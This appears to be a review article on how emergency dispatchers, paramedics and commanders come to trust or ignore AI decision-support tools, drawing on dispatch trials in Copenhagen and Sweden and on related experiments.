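# Trust calibration between emergency responders and AI decision-support tools: how exercises are designed and what they measure

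## Responders, their AI tools and what calibrated trust means

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a tool to the tool's reliability. It has become a practical concern in the emergency services because dispatchers, paramedics, incident commanders and emergency managers increasingly receive advice from artificial intelligence (AI) that is sometimes wrong. These decision-support tools raise alerts, compute risk scores, suggest diagnoses or recommend actions, but leave the decision to the responder. A responder who follows a tool too readily will repeat its mistakes, and one who disregards it loses any help it could have given. Trust exercises are practice sessions designed to measure or correct either habit.

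A dispatcher might take a call from a woman who thinks her collapsed father is breathing, while an alert on the dispatcher's screen suggests cardiac arrest. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes such a tool, which its developers trained and tested on recorded calls to the emergency medical dispatch centre in Copenhagen. A neural network turns the audio into text, a classifier labels the text as likely cardiac arrest or not, and the dispatcher receives the result with no explanation.

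The alert is worth taking seriously because gasping after the heart has stopped can be mistaken for breathing, and up to 25% of out-of-hospital cardiac arrests go unrecognised in the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. There are also reasons to doubt it. Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that, in Danish research, software from the company Corti detected arrests faster than dispatchers did but raised more false alarms. The review *Cardiac Arrest* cites a randomised trial in which such alerts did not significantly improve recognition.

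How much the dispatcher should trust the alert depends on how often such alerts are correct, and more specifically on how often they are correct in calls with a similar caller and similar noise on the line. What the dispatcher should do also depends on the consequences of each choice. If only four alerts in ten were correct, it would be reasonable to doubt every one and still ask again about the father's breathing, because asking takes seconds and a missed cardiac arrest can kill.

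### Four groups of responders

In *Survey*, Carey (2026) reported that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. The figure combines centres that already use AI daily with those only considering it. Respondents also wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription and translation, which involves less advice than the cardiac-arrest alert.

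Dispatchers have the best-documented tools. In Seattle, Corti's software analyses every 911 medical call to the fire department. Since December 2023 it has sent dispatchers a pop-up prompt when it classes a caller as suitable for a nurse line instead of an immediate ambulance. Dispatchers make the final decision, and an assistant fire chief told Beekman that nobody is penalised for ignoring a prompt. The decision matters because callers on the nurse line may wait hours for an ambulance. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), dispatch nurses in Sweden received risk scores to help them choose which of several waiting patients should get the first free ambulance. Such research, with working dispatchers and live calls, is rare. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*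 (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) identified 18 studies published since 2021. Only two were randomised trials, and they showed no consistent improvement across dispatch outcomes.

Ambulance crews do not yet use the AI tools that give advice. In August 2026, Seattle's crews began a pilot of at least six months with an app that transcribes the conversation with the patient and extracts the medically relevant details. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* requires the crew to correct the transcript, check the extracted details and then paste them into the medical record by hand. The app is a record-keeping aid, but a wrong medication in the record can mislead the next clinician just as bad advice can.

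A Swedish tool called On Scene Injury Severity Prediction comes closer to advice because it estimates the risk that a trauma patient is severely injured. Bakidou, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collaboration for prehospital trauma triage*, worked on its design with eight people, including ambulance staff, doctors and industry representatives. The group saw it as a second opinion, most useful for borderline patients such as an elderly person who has fallen at home. It is not yet in live use.

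Accuracy alone would not determine how crews should treat such a tool. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* cites a retrospective study of 117 patients for whom paramedics intended to activate the hospital's heart-attack team before arrival. The false-activation rate was 34 percentage points lower with software reading the heart trace than with the paramedics' judgement. The comparison does not show whether a paramedic with a patient in pain would have believed the software and stood the team down.

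Incident commanders, who direct the response at a fire or disaster scene, are harder to match with a particular product. *Resilient Systems* (2026) draws on 17 interviews, six of them with fire department staff, in Northern Virginia, where emergency agencies have introduced an AI chatbot for operational support. A chatbot for general operations is only partly relevant to a commander deciding whether to pull a crew out of a building.

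Emergency managers plan for disasters and coordinate agencies during them, usually from an office or operations centre and with more time than a dispatcher has. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a case study based on workshops with American managers, describes AI that plans evacuation routes and improves hazard forecasts, and the use of ChatGPT in training. Most of the managers remained cautious. They worried about accuracy and bias, about systems that don't show how they reach an answer, and about relying on them too much.

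### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

The standard definition of trust, from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. The dispatcher on the cardiac-arrest call faces uncertainty because they cannot see the patient, and vulnerability because they will have to answer for the decision. Trust matters little when a responder has nothing to lose or can verify the answer at a glance.

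Reliance is what the responder does in response to the tool, such as starting instructions for chest compressions because of an alert. A dispatcher who skips a check and moves on to the next question because no alert has appeared is also relying on the tool, though this case is easy to overlook.

Lee and See treat trust as part of a sequence that social psychologists had developed to explain behaviour in general. Beliefs about the tool shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time, among other things, affect that last step. A paramedic who trusts an injury score may never open it because both hands are busy. Another may doubt the score but follow it for fear of blame if the patient deteriorates after an override. In a workshop that Bakidou and colleagues held, participants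 suggested that crews afraid of organisational punishment carry out additional assessments and treatments even when these are unnecessary.

The gap between attitude and behaviour also appears in experiments, though not with emergency responders. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six more recent studies of advice from AI. Only one deliberately introduced errors by the AI, and in that study people's trust ratings fell further than their reliance did. One experiment is weak support for a general rule, but it is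 enough to make a questionnaire after a training day poor evidence that responders will act differently on their next shift.

Compliance is a narrower measure of behaviour, defined as the share of decisions that match the tool's recommendation. In the Swedish case, a nurse complies by sending the first ambulance to the patient with the highest risk score. Compliance is easy to count, which makes it attractive for trials in live service, but a nurse who would have chosen the same patient unaided counts as compliant without having relied on the score. The measure also counts agreement with a wrong recommendation the same as agreement with a right one.

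Seattle's fire department put the rise in calls sent to the nurse line at 32%, after a Corti news release had given 50%. Neither figure shows whether the additional callers should have been sent there. The department's medical director had also hoped that the prompts would even out how often different dispatchers used the line, but they did not, according to a symposium report that Beekman cites.

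Appropriate reliance, which means following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, is what matters for patients. To score it, an evaluator has to know which recommendations were right, and in live service the evaluator may learn that days later or never.

### Over-trust, under-trust and the errors they lead to

People over-trust a tool when they trust it more than its reliability warrants, and under-trust it when they trust it less than that. Lee and See's example of over-trust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Their example of under-trust is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation. An emergency manager over-trusts software by ordering an evacuation along the route it recommends without asking whether its data include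 a flooded bridge, and under-trusts it by discarding every forecast after a single bad one.

Over-trust can appear as complacency or automation bias. Complacency is checking the tool less than its error rate warrants. In the Seattle transcription pilot, a paramedic would be complacent if they pasted the extracted details into the record without reading them because last week's were fine. Skipping some checks is not always complacent, since nobody can check everything and a very reliable tool warrants few checks. Automation bias is letting the tool's output replace one's own search for information and judgment about it. A dispatcher shows this bias if they stop asking about chest pain after seeing a nurse-line prompt, or transfer the call even after the caller mentions chest pain. Mehrotra and colleagues note that early researchers used both terms for the same phenomenon, and in practice the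 two habits often occur together.

The resulting mistakes take two forms. In an omission error, the responder misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, a dispatcher sees no cardiac-arrest alert and assumes there is no arrest, so nobody starts compressions. In a commission error, the responder follows a wrong recommendation, such as a prompt to send a patient with a failing heart to the nurse line. An exercise that contains only false alerts can reveal commission errors but not omission errors.

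Under-trust also does harm, which is harder to see afterwards. A dispatcher who dismisses a correct alert makes the same decision he or she would have made without the tool, so a later reviewer may find nothing unusual.

### The two parts of calibration

In an invented example, a cardiac-arrest tool raises 100 alerts in a month, and 60 are correct. Of the 50 alerts from clear calls, 45 are correct, compared with only 15 of the 50 from calls with heavy background noise.

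| | Clear calls | Noisy calls | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that are correct | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| First dispatcher expects | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Second dispatcher expects | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Third dispatcher expects | 90% | 30% | 60% |

The first dispatcher trusts the tool too much overall. The second trusts it the right amount on average but misjudges it on every call, trusting alerts too little on clear lines and too much on noisy ones. Only the third has fully calibrated trust, with expectations that are right on average and rise and fall with the tool's reliability.

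Lee and See use "calibration" only for the match between trust and capability. They use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and the second dispatcher has none. Their third term, "specificity", is high when trust attaches to a particular function of the system or to its state at a particular moment, and low when trust attaches to the system as a whole over the long run. For example, a dispatcher may have good grounds to trust software for cardiac arrest and distrust it for stroke, or to trust it less in the week after an update.

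EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that the Seattle Fire Department began using AI on live calls in 2023 without having addressed a 2019 memo's warning that the technology could introduce bias based on callers' accents, disabilities and race. The memo did not measure how much less reliable the prompts might be for, say, a caller with a strong accent. Dispatchers need some such figure to adjust their trust.

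The research literature seldom shows how reliable a tool will be for a particular service. None of the 11 model-development studies in the dispatch review by Lee and colleagues tested its model on independent data or checked whether the predicted risks matched the rates at which patients came to harm. For tools that crews use at the scene, *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings* found few studies that explicitly addressed variables such as deprivation and geography. A service that wants its staff's trust to be calibrated may therefore first have to measure the tool's performance on its own calls.

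### What counts as a trust exercise

A trust exercise is practice with a decision-support tool, or a stand-in for one, that aims to change or measure how people rely on it. The stand-in is often a simulated AI, meaning a scripted system or a hidden person that produces the tool's advice, so that the designers control when it errs. Mistakes scripted in advance are called planted errors. In live service it is hard to tell at the time which advice is wrong, but in an exercise with planted errors the designers already know and can see at once who followed it. For example, a dispatcher might handle a dozen recorded calls with alerts on screen, including some false alerts and one real cardiac arrest with no alert, and then review the decisions with an instructor. A session that only teaches staff how to operate the tool is not a trust exercise.

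Some dispatcher training also uses AI to play callers. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes a system in Nashville that 190 people used in 1,120 sessions over six months. Trainees practise questioning a caller and following protocol, but the AI gives them no advice during the call that they could wrongly accept or reject.

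## How responders come to trust, over-trust or ignore a tool

An exercise meant to correct responders' trust in a tool has to start from the trust they bring to it, which develops over time. Responders hear about a tool before they use it, and their first shifts with it confirm or contradict what they heard. Each piece of advice then agrees or conflicts with what they already think, and checking it takes time and effort. Eventually, their usual response to the advice becomes a habit. At any of these points, responders can come to trust the tool too much or too little.

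### Expectations before first use

*From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 emergency medical technicians and paramedics across the United States, conducted in June and July 2025. The interviewees rarely used AI on calls, so most of their comments were predictions. Nineteen worried about accuracy, including invented answers. Thirteen said AI lacks the judgement and feel for a scene that their work requires, and 11 feared losing professional autonomy. The sample leans towards people early in their careers, since 12 of the 25 were basic-level technicians, with an average of 2.4 years' experience.

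Ambulance crews also have reason to doubt second-hand information. Most of the interviewees had learned to expect distortion between the 911 caller and the crew, and one had responded to calls logged as abdominal pain and found a cardiac arrest. A crew with that experience may well be just as suspicious of an AI summary of a call, whether or not the summary is accurate.

Firefighters in Philadelphia had similar reservations. In *Exploring the Integration of AI Decision Support in the Philadelphia Fire Department*, Richio (2024) interviewed staff about tools the department might adopt. The main themes included culture and buy-in as obstacles, a wish for humans to keep making the decisions, and a preference for starting slowly and showing the tools' value first.

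An endorsement can raise responders' trust in a tool before they have used it. *Taking a leap of faith* (Nichele, Weerawardhana and Lu, 2025) uses the term "instantaneous trust" for trust that forms without the usual time and experience. The paper describes an earlier study in which most participants complied with a robot's instructions in emergency scenarios. Information about the reputation and relevant expertise of the person responsible for the robot persuaded them most, and they did not need assurance that the instruction was correct. A fire chief's backing could have the same effect on a crew, although it is little evidence of how often the tool is wrong in their district.

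Nichele and colleagues surveyed 26 rescue professionals in the UK between February and August 2023, 17 of them from fire and rescue services. Respondents thought autonomous systems such as drones and robots could help rescue operations by communicating with the public, but they raised concerns about accountability, reliability, adaptability and cost. The survey is thin evidence about reliance on advice, because three of its eight questions concerned how rescuers win the public's trust, and those on autonomous systems covered their current use, feasibility and risks. The researchers also recruited partly through the project's industry partners, who may know people unusually open to the technology.

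### Early experience

A responder's first use of a tool can correct a mistaken expectation only if the responder can tell whether the advice was good. A study of simulated first aid illustrates how hard that can be, though its participants were not responders.

In *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*, Grace, Son and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 students and staff at an American university, none of whom had formal first-aid training. Each entered a cubicle containing a mannequin bleeding heavily from a shoulder wound. A phone rang, and ChatGPT answered aloud as a 911 call-taker, asking questions and giving instructions. The participant had no other help. Trained evaluators scored the first aid from 1 to 5, according to whether the participant found the right wound, covered it, pressed firmly and kept pressing.

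Only five of the 25 participants scored 3 or more, which meant they had controlled the bleeding properly. ChatGPT's instructions were inconsistent. It told 24 participants to apply pressure but only 18 to maintain it, and it told 13 to reposition the victim's body, which can do harm in some cases. Participants seldom questioned the instructions, and none asked for a specific instruction.

On a trust scale from 5 to 25, the five people who did well averaged 18.0 and the 20 who did badly averaged 18.6. The only person with a perfect first-aid score rated their trust at 14, among the lowest in the study, while the only person who gave the maximum rating of 25 had the lowest possible first-aid score.

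The result means that participants' trust was unrelated to how the treatment went. One participant who scored 2 said the advice had "actually worked". The result does not mean that people trusted bad advice, because both groups heard much the same instructions and the low scores partly reflect how well people carried them out. A paramedic would recognise a badly dressed wound and would probably be harder to reassure, but a dispatcher who never learns what happened to the caller is closer to the participants' position.

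People may still rely on a machine once an alarm sounds, even if they have seen it fail. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment that Paul Robinette and colleagues ran with 42 volunteers, most of them college students. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room. On some runs the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Smoke then filled the hallway, and the robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway the volunteer had come in through.

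All 26 people in the main comparison followed the robot, although half had watched it lose its way minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up tests, some people still obeyed when it directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The researchers had expected the opposite, because people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency had not trusted a robot that made mistakes. They suggested that people under time pressure saw the robot as an authority figure, but this is conjecture. Volunteers may also have assumed that a university experiment would not lead them into danger.

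The volunteers in the 2016 study had nobody else to watch. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an evacuation in which the robot pointed one way and the crowd went another. People were more likely to follow the robot if it gave an explanation, even an uninformative one. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that most people follow the crowd when groups run towards a different exit. Responders usually work in crews, so a colleague who ignores the tool may influence them more than the tool does.

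*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, a preregistered replication of another robot-guided evacuation, found that people's choice of exit and trust in the robot were much the same in virtual reality as in a physical building. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build virtual exercises.

### Agreement with one's own judgement

By the time a tool's advice arrives, an experienced responder often has a plan. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders and developed a model of how such plans form, called recognition-primed decision-making. In this model, the expert recognises a familiar pattern, which brings to mind an action that usually works. They imagine carrying it out and act if they foresee no problems. Otherwise they adjust the plan or try another, considering one option at a time rather than comparing several.

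Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations*, contrast this with official command doctrine, which requires commanders to collect information, analyse it, generate alternatives, evaluate them and choose the best. Their analysis comes from EMERDEC, an Austrian-funded project on decisions in the first minutes of an incident. They argue that many decision-support tools assume the doctrine's sequence, and that this mismatch may be one reason commanders have adopted so few of them.

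Suppose a commander arrives at a house fire, sees smoke from one upstairs window and is already picturing a crew taking a hose up the stairs. A decision-support tool ranks three options: attack from inside, attack from outside, and wait for a second engine. If the top option matches the commander's plan, the ranking adds little except reassurance. If it doesn't, the commander has to stop, work out how the software ranked the options and compare them. Experience had made that slow process unnecessary, so ignoring the tool is often easier.

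Recognition works less well when the hazard is unfamiliar or the cues are misleading. Kern and colleagues discuss the 2013 fire at a fertiliser facility in West, Texas. It looked to the crews like an ordinary structure fire, and their routines favoured going in to fight it. They did not foresee how quickly the ammonium nitrate stored there could explode, and the blast killed several firefighters. A warning about the one fact that does not fit the pattern might help a commander in that position more than a ranked list. Kern and colleagues likewise want tools that help responders interpret a situation, and they caution that large amounts of raw data may only add to the workload. They base this on earlier research and accident reports. EMERDEC also runs virtual-reality simulations with eye-tracking and heart-rate sensors, but the paper reports no measurements from them.

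Such a warning would contradict the commander, and people tend to trust advice less when it contradicts them. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, tested this online with 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three scenarios about a fleeing suspect, saw a simulated AI recommend one of two locations, and chose which one to cover. The researchers had learned from interviews which location officers would normally prefer. For a cash-machine robbery, officers preferred the one near the highway because they expect those robbers to escape in fast cars. Some recommendations came with a short explanation.

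| Average trust in the recommendation (1 to 7) | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fits officers' usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Contradicts it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted advice that fit their own judgment more than advice that contradicted it, and the difference was statistically significant. Explanations had no statistically significant effect. Officers were somewhat more likely to follow a recommendation they trusted more, with each extra point of trust associated with about 28% higher odds. Even contradicting advice scored above the midpoint of the trust scale, so Selten and colleagues' claim that officers trust only advice that confirms what they already thought is stronger than their figures support.

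Some discounting of contrary advice is also reasonable. If an officer and a tool each pick the better of two locations 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the tool is right about 94% of the time when they agree but only half the time when they disagree. Trusting the tool less after a disagreement is therefore well calibrated, but dismissing it every time is not. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the tool is right if the two share a source of error, for instance because the software learned from records of where officers had gone before. The Dutch scenarios had no correct answer, so they cannot show whether the officers discounted contrary advice too much.

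Later research offers little evidence that explanations will solve the problem. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared written, visual and combined explanations of a predictive-policing tool among retired police officers and members of the public. The combined form raised the officers' trust without improving their decisions, and no form produced appropriate trust. Two of the Dutch researchers also co-wrote *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025), a chapter arguing that reliance in law enforcement should be understood in context.

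### The cost of checking and overriding

Checking a tool's output is worthwhile when the chance of catching an error, multiplied by the harm the error would do, is greater than the harm from the delay. The delay is short for a dispatcher who repeats a question, but a paramedic who doubts an injury score may have to repeat an examination in a moving ambulance.

Time pressure makes a tool's advice harder to check, and the effect depends on how the advice arrives. If a crew has to open the tool and type in details, they may not use it. Four of the ambulance staff whom Hou and colleagues interviewed thought AI would take too long in the field, especially if they had to verify its answers elsewhere. If the advice is already on the screen, accepting it may be quickest. Earlier experiments that Hou and colleagues cite found that people relied more on AI suggestions when they had little time to look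 at the case beforehand. People followed them less blindly when they had enough time to think afterwards.

Stress also affects which checks people remember to make. In a simulated cardiac emergency described in the same paper, paramedics under high stress still completed well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their communication, recall of the case and overall performance got worse. Similarly, nine of the 25 interviewees said they fall back on their training under pressure. A crew that has practised checking the tool's output is therefore more likely to do so on a stressful call than a crew that only knows it should.

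Rank can make a tool hard to override even when its advice is easy to check. Kern and colleagues list hierarchy and collective norms among the things that influence which actions seem acceptable at an incident. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI advice with hospital trauma clinicians. One surgical resident, still in training, expected to be afraid of going against the AI in real time. The resident assumed that its developers had trained it on the best standard of care, but admitted having no idea how accurate it was. A senior surgeon had less confidence in the system than in colleagues, whose training was familiar. A junior clinician who wrongly overrides the tool has more to justify than a senior one, but two people are too few to establish an effect of rank.

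Accountability can encourage responders either to question a tool or to defer to it. Nine of the ambulance staff raised liability, and one pointed out that a clinician who used the wrong protocol on the AI's advice would still be liable. That liability gives clinicians a reason to check the advice. Two others feared that managers would use AI to monitor them or to judge, in hindsight, decisions made under extreme time pressure. A crew that expects a reviewer to compare every decision with the tool's recommendation has a reason to comply even when it has doubts. Seattle's policy of not penalising dispatchers who ignore a prompt removes part of the pressure to comply.

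### Habit

With enough use, people stop assessing each piece of advice separately. Rahman et al. (2026) concluded from interviews with clinicians that explanations are critical for establishing trust in a tool but become less important as people gain expertise and learn from experience that the tool is useful. Skipping the separate assessments saves effort and does no harm while the tool's reliability stays the same.

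People who check a tool less also find fewer of its mistakes. A paramedic who no longer reads the details that an app extracts will see no errors in them, and may take that as proof that the app is reliable. Rejection can also sustain itself. One of the ambulance staff predicted that if a tool lost its connection in the field, nobody would ever take it out again. A crew that abandoned the tool would never discover that a later version worked.

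Responders are aware of the danger of relying too much on a tool. Nine of the 25 ambulance staff mentioned over-reliance and loss of skill, especially among less experienced colleagues, and complacency was one of the main themes in Philadelphia. In *Are We Training Firefighters or AI Dependents?*, McComb (2025) fears that officers who get used to asking ChatGPT in the office will hesitate over decisions at a fire. McComb, a fire chief in Michigan, still lets staff use it for memos and long reports. The fear is an opinion, prompted by a story about someone who used ChatGPT to understand an email, and McComb gives no example of such hesitation at an incident.

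Short experiments cannot show whether responders will come to over-trust a tool they use for years. The Dutch officers showed little sign of automation bias, but they were using a mock system for the first time. Selten and colleagues acknowledge that automation bias occurs mainly in fields where people have worked with highly reliable systems for years.

### Do responders mainly distrust AI?

The 25 ambulance staff interviewed were cautious mostly about particular risks of using AI in the field and did not reject its advice altogether. Nineteen mentioned using AI for education, such as tutoring or writing practice scenarios, and six used it for work tasks such as reports. Asked what they would want from it on calls, the group suggested help with protocols, drug doses and diagnosis, and even a tool to check their own work. These are only their own accounts of what they do and want.

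The trauma clinicians are more informative because they made decisions with the AI's recommendations in front of them and then discussed them. Twelve ignored the recommendations, which was consistent with the caution they expressed. Some said the advice lacked nuance, and others did not trust a system that could be wrong and came with no information about its training. Other clinicians were less cautious in practice than in what they said. An emergency physician described changing some decisions after seeing the recommendations without always being sure the changes were correct, and one participant suspected that clinicians quickly and unconsciously anchor on what the AI recommends.

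Participants had fewer concerns about a version that only summarised patient information. The resident who was afraid to contradict a recommendation expected such a summary to be "pretty objective". Over-trust in summaries may be the easiest to miss, because a summary can leave out a falling blood pressure without recommending anything a clinician would think to question.

Responders' general opinions of AI are therefore a poor guide to what they will do with a particular piece of advice. The experiments are limited because neither the police officers nor the trauma clinicians were dealing with a real suspect or patient. The best evidence from real emergencies comes from dispatch trials, which recorded how often staff followed a tool's advice during live calls.

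## What two dispatch trials show about reliance in live service

In two randomised trials, one in Copenhagen and one in central Sweden, dispatchers saw an AI tool's advice in some live cases but not in others. The software stored the hidden advice, so the researchers could measure how often dispatchers' decisions matched advice they had not seen. Subtracting that rate from the rate of compliance with displayed advice gives a rough measure of how much the advice changed decisions.

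### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Copenhagen's emergency medical service takes about 130,000 emergency calls a year. Nurses make up 70% of its dispatchers and paramedics the rest. Its cardiac-arrest software monitors each call and recalculates the probability of an arrest every second. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested the software from September 2018 to December 2019 (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). Whenever the probability passed a set threshold, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

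The alert was displayed conspicuously on the dispatcher's main screen. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) notes that it gave no confidence level. The absence of an alert was even harder to interpret. It could mean that the software had detected no arrest, had suppressed an alert or was not running. Server problems kept the software from processing a quarter of the calls.

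Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021) report in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* that, to prepare dispatchers, the lead researcher presented the tool and the protocol at four staff meetings, each with an hour of training. For a month before the trial, the software displayed every alert so that most dispatchers would see one, and the researcher was in the dispatch centre to answer questions.

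Published accounts of the dispatchers' instructions differ. Blomberg et al. write that dispatchers could ignore an alert or, if they heeded it, had to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. Zicari et al. and Amann et al. add that the dispatcher asked the caller again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. Members of the trial team co-wrote both later papers, so this step was probably part of the protocol. A dispatcher who asked again and concluded that the alert was false used the tool properly, even though the alert did not change the response.

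The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the software had suspected an arrest and the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry later confirmed one.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
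| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

The differences in recognition (p = .15), time to recognition and time to CPR instructions were not statistically significant. On average, the software identified a possible cardiac arrest about 20 seconds before the dispatcher did, but showing dispatchers the alert did little to speed up their response.

The software detected 85.0% of the 1,110 arrests in all the calls it processed, and dispatchers recognised 77.5%, but an alert can help only when the software detects an arrest that the dispatcher would otherwise miss or recognise later. Zicari and colleagues report that the software and the dispatchers missed the same patients, though the software missed fewer. With alerts hidden, dispatchers still recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the software had detected, so alerts could have raised recognition of those arrests by at most 9.5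 percentage points.

The researchers planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. A rough calculation from the published counts puts the true effect between a loss of about 2 points and a gain of about 7, so a modest benefit is still possible.

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and Amann and colleagues wrote that dispatchers rarely acted on them adequately. Those descriptions are too strong for the true alerts, since dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when an alert was on screen. However, they would have recognised most of those arrests without the alert. The best estimate of the alert's effect on recognition is the 2.6-point difference between the groups.

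### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

Only 17.8% of the calls the software flagged as arrests were arrests, compared with 55.8% of those the dispatchers flagged. The software correctly raised no alert on 97.4% of calls without an arrest, but arrests are so rare that false alerts still outnumbered true ones. In 10,000 calls, about 66 concern an arrest, and the software flags 56 of those. It also flags 2.6% of the other 9,934 calls, which adds 258 false alerts, so 56 of its 314 alerts are correct.

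An alert is less likely to be correct when the dispatcher has listened to the same call and does not suspect an arrest. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that if dispatchers had acted on every alert, including the hidden ones, they would have recognised 54 more arrests, 22 in the group that saw alerts and 32 in the group that did not. They would also have sent a full cardiac-arrest response to 1,519 more patients who were not in arrest. The other 2,764 false alerts were for patients who received that response anyway.

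By that count, when the software classified a call as a suspected arrest and the dispatcher had not treated it as one, the software was right about one time in 29. The figure is rough because the trial excluded some confirmed arrests from its main analysis. It still suggests that dispatchers were usually right when they trusted their own judgement over an alert.

Dispatchers who doubt an alert are usually right, but that does not justify skipping the check. If asking again about consciousness and breathing takes ten seconds, a dispatcher would spend just under five minutes checking 29 such alerts and might uncover one additional arrest. Zicari and colleagues cite evidence that the chance of survival falls by about 10% with every minute without resuscitation.

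It is harder to say whether dispatchers should send the full response without checking. The 1,519 extra responses would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, or about three a day. Amann and colleagues suggest that patients would probably do best if dispatchers followed the software in most cases and watched only for glaring errors. The small increase in ambulances supports this view, but it does not show how often a physician-staffed vehicle would have been at a false alarm when a real arrest came in.

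Dispatchers who saw alerts still missed 22 arrests. The published results include the number of recognised arrests but not the number of repeated questions, so it is unclear whether these dispatchers overlooked the alert, dismissed it, or asked again and got a misleading answer. More questions may not always have helped, since 17 callers in the alert group could not reach the patient. Blomberg and colleagues do not report how many of those 17 patients were among the 22 missed arrests.

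No empirical study has investigated why dispatchers disregarded alerts, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* Zicari and colleagues suggest that dispatchers may have distrusted the alert or become less attentive after many false ones (alert fatigue). The display may also have been too easy to disregard. Dispatchers had helped design it, and the assessors wondered whether they had preferred a version that put little pressure on them.

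Dispatchers had few chances to learn from experience how far to trust the tool. The service had about 65 dispatchers, so the 2,581 alerts assigned for display averaged about 40 per dispatcher over 16 months, and only about seven of those 40 were true. At most 22 dispatchers can have missed an arrest despite an alert, and they may never have known they missed it. Zicari and colleagues found no structured way for ambulance crews to tell dispatchers what they had found at the scene.

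### Choosing the sickest patient in Sweden

In the Swedish trial, dispatchers had to choose which of several waiting patients should get the only free ambulance, a choice they face with or without AI. Spangler and colleagues ran the trial in Uppsala from February 2021 to December 2024, adding neighbouring Västmanland in June 2024. The two regions have about half a million people and 32 ambulances at peak hours. Each dispatch centre has two or three nurses answering calls and one ambulance dispatcher. The trial covered only adults who, in a nurse's judgement, needed an ambulance but not lights and sirens.

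When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher first excluded situations in which something other than illness would decide which patient got it, such as distance or a patient lying outdoors in the cold. The dispatcher then selected the waiting patients and pressed a button, and the software randomly assigned the situation to one of two groups. In the tool group, the screen marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was not. Clicking the marker showed more information about the assessment. In the comparison group, the software calculated the scores but did not display them. Dispatchers in both groups conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and could choose any of the patients.

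The model uses what the nurses record, including their free-text notes and the answers they enter during the call. It estimates the likelihood of four outcomes: abnormal findings when the crew arrives, treatment by the crew, transport to hospital with lights and sirens, and either hospital admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days. The risk score is a weighted combination of these four estimates.

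The researchers judged each choice using the National Early Warning Score, which rates how ill a patient is from vital signs such as pulse and temperature. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, or one tied for highest, based on the crew's first measurements.

In 1,245 situations, dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the tool and 62.5% without it (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). Random choices would have been correct 55.7% of the time, because most situations involved only two patients and ties counted as correct. Dispatchers beat chance by 6.8 percentage points without the tool and by 12.6 with it.

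The advice changed what dispatchers did. They sent the ambulance to the patient with the highest risk score in 80.9% of situations when the screen marked that patient, and in 54.0% when it did not. About two-thirds of this compliance would have happened without the marker, which changed the choice in roughly 27 of every 100 situations. Accuracy improved in only about six of every 100, so many of the changed choices must have made no difference to accuracy or replaced a correct choice with a wrong one.

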